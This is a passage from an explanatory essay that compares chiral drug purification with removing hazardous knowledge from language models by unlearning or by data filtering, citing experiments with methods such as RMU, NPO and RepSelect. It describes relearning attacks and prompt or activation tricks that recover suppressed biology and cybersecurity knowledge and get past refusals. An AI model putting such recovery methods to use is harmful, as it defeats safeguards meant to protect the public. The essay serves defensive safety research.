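These rules concern the product's composition and behaviour. The manufacturing route matters only because the choice of quality tests should reflect it. The policy preceded a marked shift towards single-enantiomer drugs, though *Stereoselective Biotransformation* notes that many chiral drugs in use are still racemates.

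### Thalidomide and ibuprofen

Popular accounts often cite thalidomide as the main argument for pure enantiomers. Doctors in the late 1950s prescribed the drug, sold as a racemate, as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb malformations in children whose mothers had taken it. In 1979, Blaschke and colleagues reported that only the S form caused malformations in animals, which suggested that selling the pure R form would have prevented the disaster.

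*Structural basis of thalidomide enantiomer binding to cereblon* reports that the S form binds about ten times as strongly as the R form to cereblon, the protein through which thalidomide causes the malformations. But the two forms also turn into each other. Tokunaga, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Thalidomide Chirality in Biological Processes by the Self-disproportionation of Enantiomers*, cite a half-life for this racemisation of 12 hours in a buffer solution and one hour in blood serum.

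If that half-life is the time in which the ee halves, a pure R sample in serum would be 25% S after one hour and about 44% S after three. The drug lasts much longer, with an active half-life of 8 to 12 hours according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. A patient who took pure R thalidomide would therefore have had the S form in her blood as well, whether the factory had used resolution or asymmetric synthesis.

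This makes the 1979 result puzzling, since the animals given the R form should also have been exposed to the S form. Tokunaga and colleagues suggest that solubility explains it. Racemic thalidomide is 5.5 times less soluble in water than either pure enantiomer. When they stirred a mixture at 20% ee in water, racemic solid settled out and the ee of the dissolved part rose as high as 98%. If the same happened in the animals, most of the newly formed S molecules would have left the solution together with R molecules. They showed this in water and buffer but not in a living body, and the animals in 1979 received very large doses. *Tackling Stereochemistry in Drug Molecules with Vibrational Optical Activity* also points to problems with the animal models. None of this is good evidence that the R form would have been safe for pregnant women.

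The S form of ibuprofen is the effective painkiller, more than 100 times as potent as the R form against one of the enzymes it blocks. *Chiral Drugs* explains that liver enzymes convert R ibuprofen into S, but not the reverse, so a patient who takes pure R ends up with both forms. This conversion is useful, and selling the racemate does little harm, because the body turns some of the inactive half into the active form.

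### Five predictions

Strictly speaking, the chemistry predicts that the two routes differ in cost but that equally pure products are equal in quality. It therefore does not support the claim that filtering produces a safer model than unlearning. Applied to models, the chemistry gives five predictions that experiments could contradict.

1. Removal requires something that distinguishes the wanted from the unwanted, such as Roche's chiral amine, and so does prevention. For a model, it could be a collection of hazardous documents to unlearn or a classifier that picks out documents to filter. If the prediction is right, a developer who uses a less accurate classifier, or a less representative collection, will lose more of the retain domain for the same reduction in the forget domain. Experimenters can test this by deliberately making the classifier worse.

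2. At equal purity the history of a product leaves no trace, so an unlearned model and a filtered model with equal scores should need equal amounts of retraining. A test of this is only as good as the measure of purity, however. The FDA warns that an assay which cannot distinguish enantiomers gives misleading results when the body handles them differently. An exam could mislead in the same way if a model still has the knowledge but fails to use it in its answers. Two models with equal scores would then not be equally pure, and the analogy could survive in principle while being useless to a developer who has only the exam to go by.

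3. Removal wastes more than prevention. The evidence for this is Roche's yield of 19% against Monsanto's 47%, and the labor that Syntex needed to avoid a similar loss. In a model, the waste would be damage to the retain domain. At equal scores on the forget domain, the unlearned model should have lost more of its other abilities than the filtered one. The chemistry cannot predict the size of the gap. A resolution loses half of the material because half of a racemate is unwanted, whereas hazardous text makes up a far smaller share of a training corpus.

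4. Neither route is perfect in one pass, and combining them helps. Monsanto's crystallisation cut the unwanted form from 2.5% of the product to less than 0.5%, at a cost of a tenth of the material. Similarly, a developer could filter the training data and then unlearn whatever got through. The result should be a lower forget-domain score than filtering alone achieves, with less damage to the retain domain than unlearning would do to an unfiltered model. If unlearning adds nothing to a filtered model, or damages it just as much, the prediction is wrong.

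5. Purity lasts only if the product does not revert. Pure R thalidomide does not stay pure in the body, while pure S ibuprofen does. A model's weights do not change until somebody trains them, so the equivalent measure is tamper resistance. The likeness is limited, because racemisation stops at a 50:50 mixture and further training can take a model beyond the unfiltered baseline.

The second and fifth predictions together imply that durability does not depend on the route. Chemists slowed the racemisation of thalidomide by changing the molecule. Replacing the hydrogen atom on its chiral carbon with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, makes the molecule at least five times more stable, and a version with fluorine in that position does not racemise. If models behaved the same way, switching between unlearning and filtering would not improve tamper resistance, and a developer who wanted more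 of it would have to change something else about the model.

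## How a capability is removed from trained weights

Unlearning starts with a finished model, as chiral resolution starts with a finished racemate. The developer also needs text from each domain, called the forget examples and the retain examples. Unlearning changes the model's weights but not its size. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget examples. A developer could get exactly that by deleting those examples and repeating pretraining, so the ideal unlearned model is a perfectly filtered one. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate it with a small fraction of the compute.

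Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of the unlearning process because they wanted a method that removes a whole subject after seeing only a sample of it. They used biology papers and code-related documents as forget examples and Wikipedia articles as retain examples. They had also collected retain examples from closer subjects, which should mark the boundary between the domains more precisely, but unlearning worked better with the unrelated Wikipedia articles because the closer texts could reteach the model some of the knowledge being removed. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

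### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse and raises the loss on the forget examples. The quantity that it pushes down, its objective, is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\ln p_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget examples.

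This objective has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. In ordinary training, the correction for each token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so the correction fades as the model learns to predict it. Gradient ascent has the same factor but drives $p$ toward zero, so the correction is strongest on text that the model can no longer predict at all. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They measure forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget examples. By this measure, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, because a model that has never seen a text does not answer questions about it with gibberish.

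Researchers therefore usually combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain examples, a method called gradient difference. This limits the damage, but neither part of the objective measures the model's internal activity. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of these methods, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than back along the path of the original training, and leaves most of the model's internal representations intact.

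### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones, and the forget examples take their place. Its objective is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

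where $p_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the factor $w$ drops to 0.18 once a text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Training thus concentrates on the texts the model has not yet forgotten. If $\beta$ is very small, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

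Zhang and colleagues show mathematically, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly. They also tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on the biographies of 200 invented writers and must then forget some of them. NPO gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the writers or more, whereas earlier methods did poorly even at a tenth.

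NPO still acts only on the probabilities of particular texts. Since probabilities must add up to one, lowering some raises others, and Shankar and colleagues describe how the probability moves to paraphrases of the forgotten text. The model may therefore retain a fact even after it becomes less likely to produce the original sentence stating it.

### RMU

RMU acts on the model's internal activity. For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, or vector, that the next layers build on. RMU pushes this vector towards a random one whenever the text is hazardous. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the objective as

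$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\sum_t \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

Here $h(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is the same vector in the original model, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The first term is small when all hazardous text produces the same meaningless activity. The second is small when ordinary text produces the same activity as in the original model. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

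An earlier form of the method, called CUT, used a meaningful direction, which Li and colleagues computed by subtracting the model's activity on a prompt that called it an expert in the subject from its activity on a prompt that called it a novice. CUT changed only three layers and lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

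*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that, on hazardous text, RMU floods the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) with "junk", which makes the model's output incoherent. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. RMU therefore seems to have a shallow effect that accounts for most of the lost knowledge and a deeper one that makes the rest harder to retrieve.

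RMU also works much better on some models than on others. Atil and colleagues tried it on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and scored each from 0 to 1 by multiplying forgetting by retained general ability, both corrected for guessing. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo models by 0.01 at most. Their own variant compares only the directions of the vectors and adjusts $\alpha$ during training. It scored higher on three of the models but 0.00 on Llama, meaning that the model's general ability had fallen to the level of guessing. An RMU-like objective reduced toxic language by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues conclude that the objective has to suit what the developer wants to remove.

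### Circuit breaking

Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests. The ability to produce the harmful answer remains, so a prompt that gets past the refusal can still reach it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead change the internal activity that leads to the harmful answer. Their forget term is

$$L_{\text{CB}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h_0 \rVert}\right),$$

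where $h$ and $h_0$ are again the new and original activity on the same text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training turns the activity away from its original direction until the two are at right angles, and then the term stops pushing.

Circuit breaking is closely related to RMU. Zou and colleagues found that RMU's random target was unnecessary and that its size took a lot of work to tune, while the version with right angles balanced safety and general ability better. Like RMU, circuit breaking has a retain term that keeps activity on harmless text close to the original. Training starts with all the emphasis on the forget term and gradually shifts until both terms count equally.

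On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nine of which involved an attack. The model's conversation score hardly changed. None of the conditions included further training of the weights.

### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of the difference between losing a fact and merely failing to state it. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Suppose it had begun in 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning has removed the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if and only if

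$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that has learned to refuse the question fails this test, because its weights still depend on the answer. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so researchers look for indirect evidence. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answers to WMDP questions from the internal activity of an unlearned model. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so Li and colleagues concluded that their method did more than hide the knowledge. But a probe can only find information present in the activity, so it would also fail if a method replaced the activity with noise and left every fact in the weights.

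Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops revealing the targeted knowledge in response to ordinary questions. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is weakened but partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the examples it was meant to forget. They consider true forgetting the minimum for hazardous knowledge and found no method that achieves it.

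In a chiral resolution, the chemist removes the unwanted enantiomer from the flask and can weigh it. Unlearning, by contrast, removes nothing from the model that anyone could measure, so the evidence for removal has to come from attempts to recover the knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger devised such an attempt using facts that cannot be inferred from one another. Learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for example, does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught the held-out facts, so if the model could answer questions about them again, the information must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

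They used four sets of facts, each with 628 for retraining and 157 for the test:

- dates of twentieth-century events
- questions from unrelated subjects in MMLU
- a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that overlapped
- random birthdays of invented people, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

The experiments, run mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The strength of each method was set so that performance on the retain domain fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method that had only disrupted one format would not pass.

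The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, it was above 88% for every method, so most of the knowledge had clearly survived. The rate overstates how much survived, however, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60%, a model that knows nothing will still reach a rate of 42% by guessing.

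Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain domain dropped to 25%, retraining restored most of the event dates. In a kinetic resolution, a chemist can accept a lower yield to get a purer product, but here losing the wanted knowledge did not remove the unwanted knowledge.

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though it stayed high after RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so very little of the knowledge had survived the first two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to undo. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which insert the facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. However, Deeb and Roger had only one set of fine-tuned facts,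 and an early version of it, which contained duplicate names, had given the opposite result.

They also checked whether the test can find knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

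The test can show that knowledge has survived but cannot prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, which cannot be divided into independent facts.

### How much returns in 2026

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on RMU with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their scores. The share regained is the fraction of the lost accuracy that returned, a measure that avoids most of the problem with guessing.

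| Facts | Original accuracy | After RMU | After retraining | Share of the loss regained | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 12.3 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 19.6 |
| Event dates | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% | 8.3 |

After RMU, retraining restored almost all of the lost knowledge of cybersecurity and the event dates. It restored less of the biology knowledge, but removing biology with RMU had also done the most damage to general knowledge, reducing the MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. Xiao and colleagues also tested a method related to circuit breaking that applies the right-angle objective to the parts of each layer thought to hold most factual knowledge. After this method, retraining restored 94% of the loss in cybersecurity, 85% in biology and 59% for the event dates.

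Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, held the damage constant instead, stopping each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, RMU and NPO barely lowered the probability of correct answers about biology on the same Llama model. Together, the two experiments suggest that RMU cannot suppress this model's hazardous knowledge well without damaging its general knowledge. Both groups attribute the ease with which retraining restores hazardous knowledge to changes in internal directions that hazardous and ordinary text share. Retraining restores less after their more selective methods.

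Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by methods such as altering prompts and directly changing a model's internal activity. Yet some new methods are still tested only on how accurately the model answers questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses this test in its WMDP experiments, where its method scores lower than RMU, as intended. The lower score could reflect either better removal or better suppression.

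### The case for unlearning

Unlearning has practical advantages even when it performs poorly in tests. It works on a model that already exists, including one whose pretraining the developer did not control. Li and colleagues point out that a company can apply it again after a customer has fine-tuned a closed model. The company can also keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security staff, and give everyone else the unlearned version.

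Sondej and colleagues' method is also quick, taking 5 to 20 minutes per run, and for biology it used 567 short forget texts. In suppressing a model's tendency to condone animal abuse, 10 examples achieved more than half of the possible effect and 90 achieved nearly all of it. Sondej and colleagues did not show that so few examples would be enough for a large body of scientific knowledge. Unlearning may also save less labelling effort than it seems to, because a developer who filters can train a classifier on a small labelled set and use it to sort the rest of the data.

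A better argument for unlearning is that it can respond to what a model has learned. In the discussion of *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of its researchers argues that filtering requires a developer to work out in advance which data will lead to which capabilities, whereas unlearning works on the model's behaviour. Sondej and colleagues apply this idea by briefly training the model to display the unwanted behaviour before computing their edit, so that the edit acts on the activity responsible for that behaviour. Leaving out this step reduced the effect on harmful tendencies and on facts about real people by between 14% and 66%. It made little difference for WMDP, because the model displays that knowledge without the extra training.

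The main objection to unlearning is that it mostly suppresses a capability the developer usually wants removed. Anthropic gives this as a reason for filtering its pretraining data, noting that existing methods can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other capabilities. Suppression may still be useful as one of several safeguards for a closed model, but it is much less useful once the weights are public.

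Some tests, however, may make unlearning look less effective than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so they may be teaching it the subject again when they appear to recover knowledge it had kept. Deeb and Roger designed their test to prevent this, and they could confirm that it did for the birthdays because they had a model that had never learned them. The WMDP results lack a similar check. Real facts about biology are never as independent of one another as random birthdays, and part of the 62% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment could be new learning. To find out how much, an experimenter would have to take a model that had never read about the subject and train it on the same facts.

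## Why knowledge in weights does not separate like enantiomers

Each molecule in a racemate is entirely one enantiomer or the other, so a perfect resolution could separate them completely. A language model's weights do not divide this way, because one weight can help predict text about both vaccines and weapons, and changing it affects both. Researchers call this shared use of weights or internal directions entanglement.

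Sondej and colleagues tested this with harmless facts. For a small Llama model, they calculated the change to the weights that would make it forget that the capital of France is Paris, and then the changes for other facts. They compared these changes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 100% for identical directions and zero for unrelated ones. The changes for other capitals overlapped with the one for Paris by 84%, while the changes for facts like "water contains hydrogen" overlapped by only 7–10%. An edit meant to remove the fact about Paris will therefore also damage what the model knows about Madrid, unless something is done to prevent it.

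Protecting individual weights helps only partly. Sondej and colleagues left unchanged any weight whose update would have harmed the model's knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy. Its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain was still somewhat damaged, because the damage affected whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, and the patterns for Rome and Madrid did not match weight for weight. Leaving out whole rows and columns worked better, and cut the damage from 33% of the intended effect to 5%. Each row or column corresponds to one number in the matrix's output or input activations, so activations are a better place to look for a separation than individual weights.

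### Strong and weak components

Principal component analysis is a standard way to describe such activity. Suppose someone measures the height and arm length of a thousand people. Most of the variation runs along a line from small people to large ones, which is the first principal component. The little that remains runs across that line, from people with short arms for their height to people with long ones, and this direction is the second principal component.

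In a model, the measurements are the numbers in the activity vector, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 for each token. If $a_t$ is this vector for token $t$, the first component is the direction of unit length along which the vectors vary most,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1}\ \operatorname{Var}_t\,\langle a_t, v\rangle,$$

where $\langle a_t, v\rangle$ is the length of $a_t$ measured along $v$. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few strong components usually carry much of the variation, followed by thousands of weak ones.

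Sondej and colleagues computed the components of one layer from text that paraphrases the WMDP biology facts. They then measured how much ordinary biology text from the web varied along the same components.

| Components, strongest first | Share of variance, hazardous text | Share of variance, ordinary biology text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
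| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

Ordinary biology text relies heavily on the strong components. Each of the top ten carries about 0.45% of its variance, more than ten times as much as a component in the last row. When Sondej and colleagues translated components into the words they make more likely, the strong ones gave general terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or common words such as "the" and "in", so editing these directions is bound to disturb harmless text.

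The advantage of the weak components is that ordinary text makes so little use of them. The table from Sondej and colleagues supports this, but not their stronger claim that the weak components are specific to the hazardous text. The ratio in the last column is highest for the strong components, so the weak ones are less distinctive relative to ordinary biology. The sentences that activate weak components most are narrow in subject but not always hazardous. For one weak component in another model, they include the code name of a Soviet weapons programme and the statement that the whooping cough pathogen is a bacterium.

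### Why retraining reverses the usual edits

Standard unlearning and retraining both concentrate their changes in the strong components. In Llama-3.1-8B, four common unlearning methods, including gradient difference and NPO, put 33–41% of their measured weight change into the 50 strongest components. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text put 34% there, while RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues' method, put about 6% there. These shares count only changes within the components they analysed. The gap was wider in the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where the standard methods and fine-tuning put 50–62% into the 50 strongest components and RepSelect put about 4%.

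Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the change along each component retraining undoes. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activity in the original model, after unlearning and after retraining. The recovery along component $v_k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle},$$

which is 1 if retraining fully reverses the change and 0 if it reverses none of it. For strong components, the recovery was often above 90%, and it was much lower for weak ones. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and a method related to circuit breaking.

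They also derive why this should happen. Along each component, retraining shrinks the remaining change at a rate proportional to the component's variance $\sigma_k^2$. After $T$ steps the recovery is then

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If retraining has undone 90% of the change along a strong component, it has undone only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The mathematics is that of a kinetic resolution, and the ratio of the two variances corresponds to the selectivity factor.

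Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker could not recover the weak components even by training for a long time. Weak components carry details peculiar to individual texts, so the corrections from different texts point in different directions and largely cancel. Their derivation assumes that the edits are small and that the attacker's text has the same strong components as the unlearned text. These assumptions are plausible for a short attack with related documents, but the derivation applies less well to an attacker who has the missing facts themselves.

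### Editing the weak components

RepSelect (short for Representation Selectivity) starts from the gradient that gradient ascent would use. For one weight matrix $W$, this gradient is a sum over the tokens of the forget examples, $G = \sum_t g_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the activity entering the matrix and $g_t$ is the change in its output that would raise the loss fastest. A singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, splits $G$ into parts $\lambda_i u_i v_i^\top$ of decreasing strength $\lambda_i$. RepSelect then weakens the top $k = 512$ parts. It scales each one by $\lambda_k/\lambda_i$ on the input side and again on the output side, so the edited gradient is

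$$G' = \sum_{i \le k} \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\lambda_i}\,u_i v_i^\top + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

This reverses the order of strength among the top 512 parts, so a part that was 50 times as strong as the 512th ends up one-fiftieth as strong as the 512th. The method adds a multiple of $G'$ to the weights in a single step and chooses the multiple so that predictions on Wikipedia text stay within a fixed limit.

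On Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave the correct answers to held-out biology questions a probability of 16.0% per token. NPO lowered this to 13.7% and RepSelect to 2.0%. Retraining on related facts raised the probability to 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for the NPO model and 3.8% for the RepSelect model. RepSelect's score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%. Across three models and five forget domains, the reduction that survived retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best standard method. These multiples are large partly because the standard methods achieved little within the same limit on damage.

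Knowing how RepSelect works did not help an attacker in the experiments. Sondej and colleagues tried two versions of retraining that concentrate on the weak components, and both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Some knowledge does return, as the rise from 2.0% to 3.8% is about 13% of what RepSelect had removed. The answers the retrained model wrote itself contained 16.9% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best standard method. Some of those words would match by chance.

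RepSelect did much worse at removing a tendency. After unlearning, the probability of responses that condone animal abuse was 12.8% per token. Retraining raised it to 17.8%, only 13% lower than in the original model after the same retraining. Sondej and colleagues point out that the reduction compounds over tokens, making a 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. But this applies to one particular wording, and a model can express the same attitude in many others.

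Allowing more damage removed more knowledge. The probability of correct biology answers after retraining was 7.7% with the strictest limit on changes to Wikipedia predictions and 0.5% with a limit a hundred times looser. At the looser limit, however, the MMLU score had dropped from 71% to 49% (on a differently scored version of the exam). A kinetic resolution involves the same trade-off. The standard methods did not, because the probability stayed at 11% or more however much damage Sondej and colleagues allowed.

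Minor Component Unlearning, from Xiao and colleagues, changes the objective instead of the gradient. Before computing the loss, it removes the average activity and the strongest components from each activity vector $h$:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average and $v_1$ to $v_{K-1}$ are the strongest components. Minor Component Unlearning can modify RMU or the right-angle method related to circuit breaking. In the second case the forget term becomes

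$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle P(h),\, P(h_o)\rangle}{\lVert P(h_o)\rVert^2}\right),$$

so training changes only what remains after the projection.

It helped little on its own. The large gains came when Xiao and colleagues combined it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that filters the gradient much as RepSelect does. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions for the right-angle method. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

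| Added to the right-angle method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Minor Component Unlearning | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With both additions, retraining restored almost no biology knowledge and about 18% of the lost cybersecurity knowledge. MMLU stayed within a point of the original 65.1%. The projection probably has little effect alone because it controls the objective's target but not which weight changes achieve it. Those changes can still run partly through the strong components, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and CIR blocks them there.

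To test whether the choice of components matters, Xiao and colleagues kept CIR in place and removed the same number of components from the middle of the ranking, or the same number of random directions. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was then 36.9% or 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone, whereas removing the strongest components gave 31.6%. This is better evidence than the overlap between unlearning and retraining, which could have been a coincidence. But adding a technique that makes the model less sensitive to small weight changes also worked. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.5%, further than Minor Component Unlearning did, though it did worse than CIR alone on biology.

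### The components as a resolving agent

In RepSelect, the forget examples and the components computed from them act as a resolving agent. The first prediction from the chemistry was that a method that distinguished the two domains less well would damage the retain domain more for the same amount of forgetting.

The experiments mostly support it. When Sondej and colleagues kept the text and gradient the same but left out the step that weakens the strong components, the method unlearned little before it reached the limit on damage. The quality of the forget examples also mattered. Deeb and Roger had used paraphrases that surround the hazardous fact with general remarks about caution and oversight, while Sondej and colleagues used sentences that state only the fact. They report that cutting the padding greatly reduced the damage, but give no figures for this comparison. They also had 20 sentences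 written for each question and found that using more than three made unlearning worse, probably because the later ones were poorer.

Information about the retain domain can also help. In follow-up tests, Sondej and colleagues computed the components from retain examples and weakened the strong ones more sharply. For facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the answer probability after retraining from 37.5% to 23.8%, but it made almost no difference for the WMDP subjects. There is a mathematical reason to expect a gain, since the most effective edit for a given disturbance to the retain domain divides each direction by its variance on retain text and so avoids the directions that the wanted knowledge uses most.

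However, retain examples closer to the harmful text did not always work better. In the experiments on animal abuse, a language model rewrote each harmful example as a harmless near-copy, but these worked only about as well as ready-made safe examples. Li and colleagues found that unrelated Wikipedia articles worked better than texts close to the forget domain. The prediction holds for the text to be forgotten and for the choice of components, but the evidence on retain text is mixed.

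A chemist wants the resolving agent that produces the largest difference in solubility between the two salts, but unlearning should leave alone the components where hazardous and ordinary biology text differ most on average. These are the model's strong components, which were at least 20 times better aligned with that difference than the weak ones. They mark the general topic, which the model needs for harmless questions and which retraining quickly restores.

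### Equal outputs and unequal relearning

The second prediction was that an unlearned model and a filtered model with equal scores would need the same amount of retraining to regain the capability. *Distillation robustifies unlearning* reports a test of this prediction under conditions more favourable to it than any exam could provide.

The researchers trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the forget domain. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone and called it the oracle, because it behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. This measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and is zero only if they are identical. The loss fell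 almost to zero, so the bilingual model now made nearly the same predictions as the oracle on both Korean and English text.

Still, when the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle at every learning rate they tried. They got the same result in a second version of the experiment, in which the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

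A second model, trained from random starting weights to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so imitation itself did not cause the first imitator's faster relearning. This result is the basis for using distillation as a remedy. Both imitators had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, but they started from different weights, and only the first imitator's weights had ever encoded Korean.

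A model can retain knowledge after unlearning because the training objective measures only its outputs. Once those outputs match the target, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so further training does little to remove whatever knowledge remains in the weights. The objective cannot distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has stopped using it.

This contradicts the prediction in any form a developer could use. The analogy could hold only if purity could be measured by something other than the model's outputs. If purity is measured by how quickly the model relearns the capability, the prediction becomes true by definition and no experiment could test it. Chemists avoid this circularity because they can measure enantiomeric excess without waiting for the sample to racemise.

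Researchers are looking for a comparable measure inside models. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares a model's activity before and after unlearning on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and also examines how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Similarity was near 1 when retraining could reverse the forgetting, and persistently low when the change was severe and irreversible. The score is useful as a warning sign, but a low score can also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model's representations in general.

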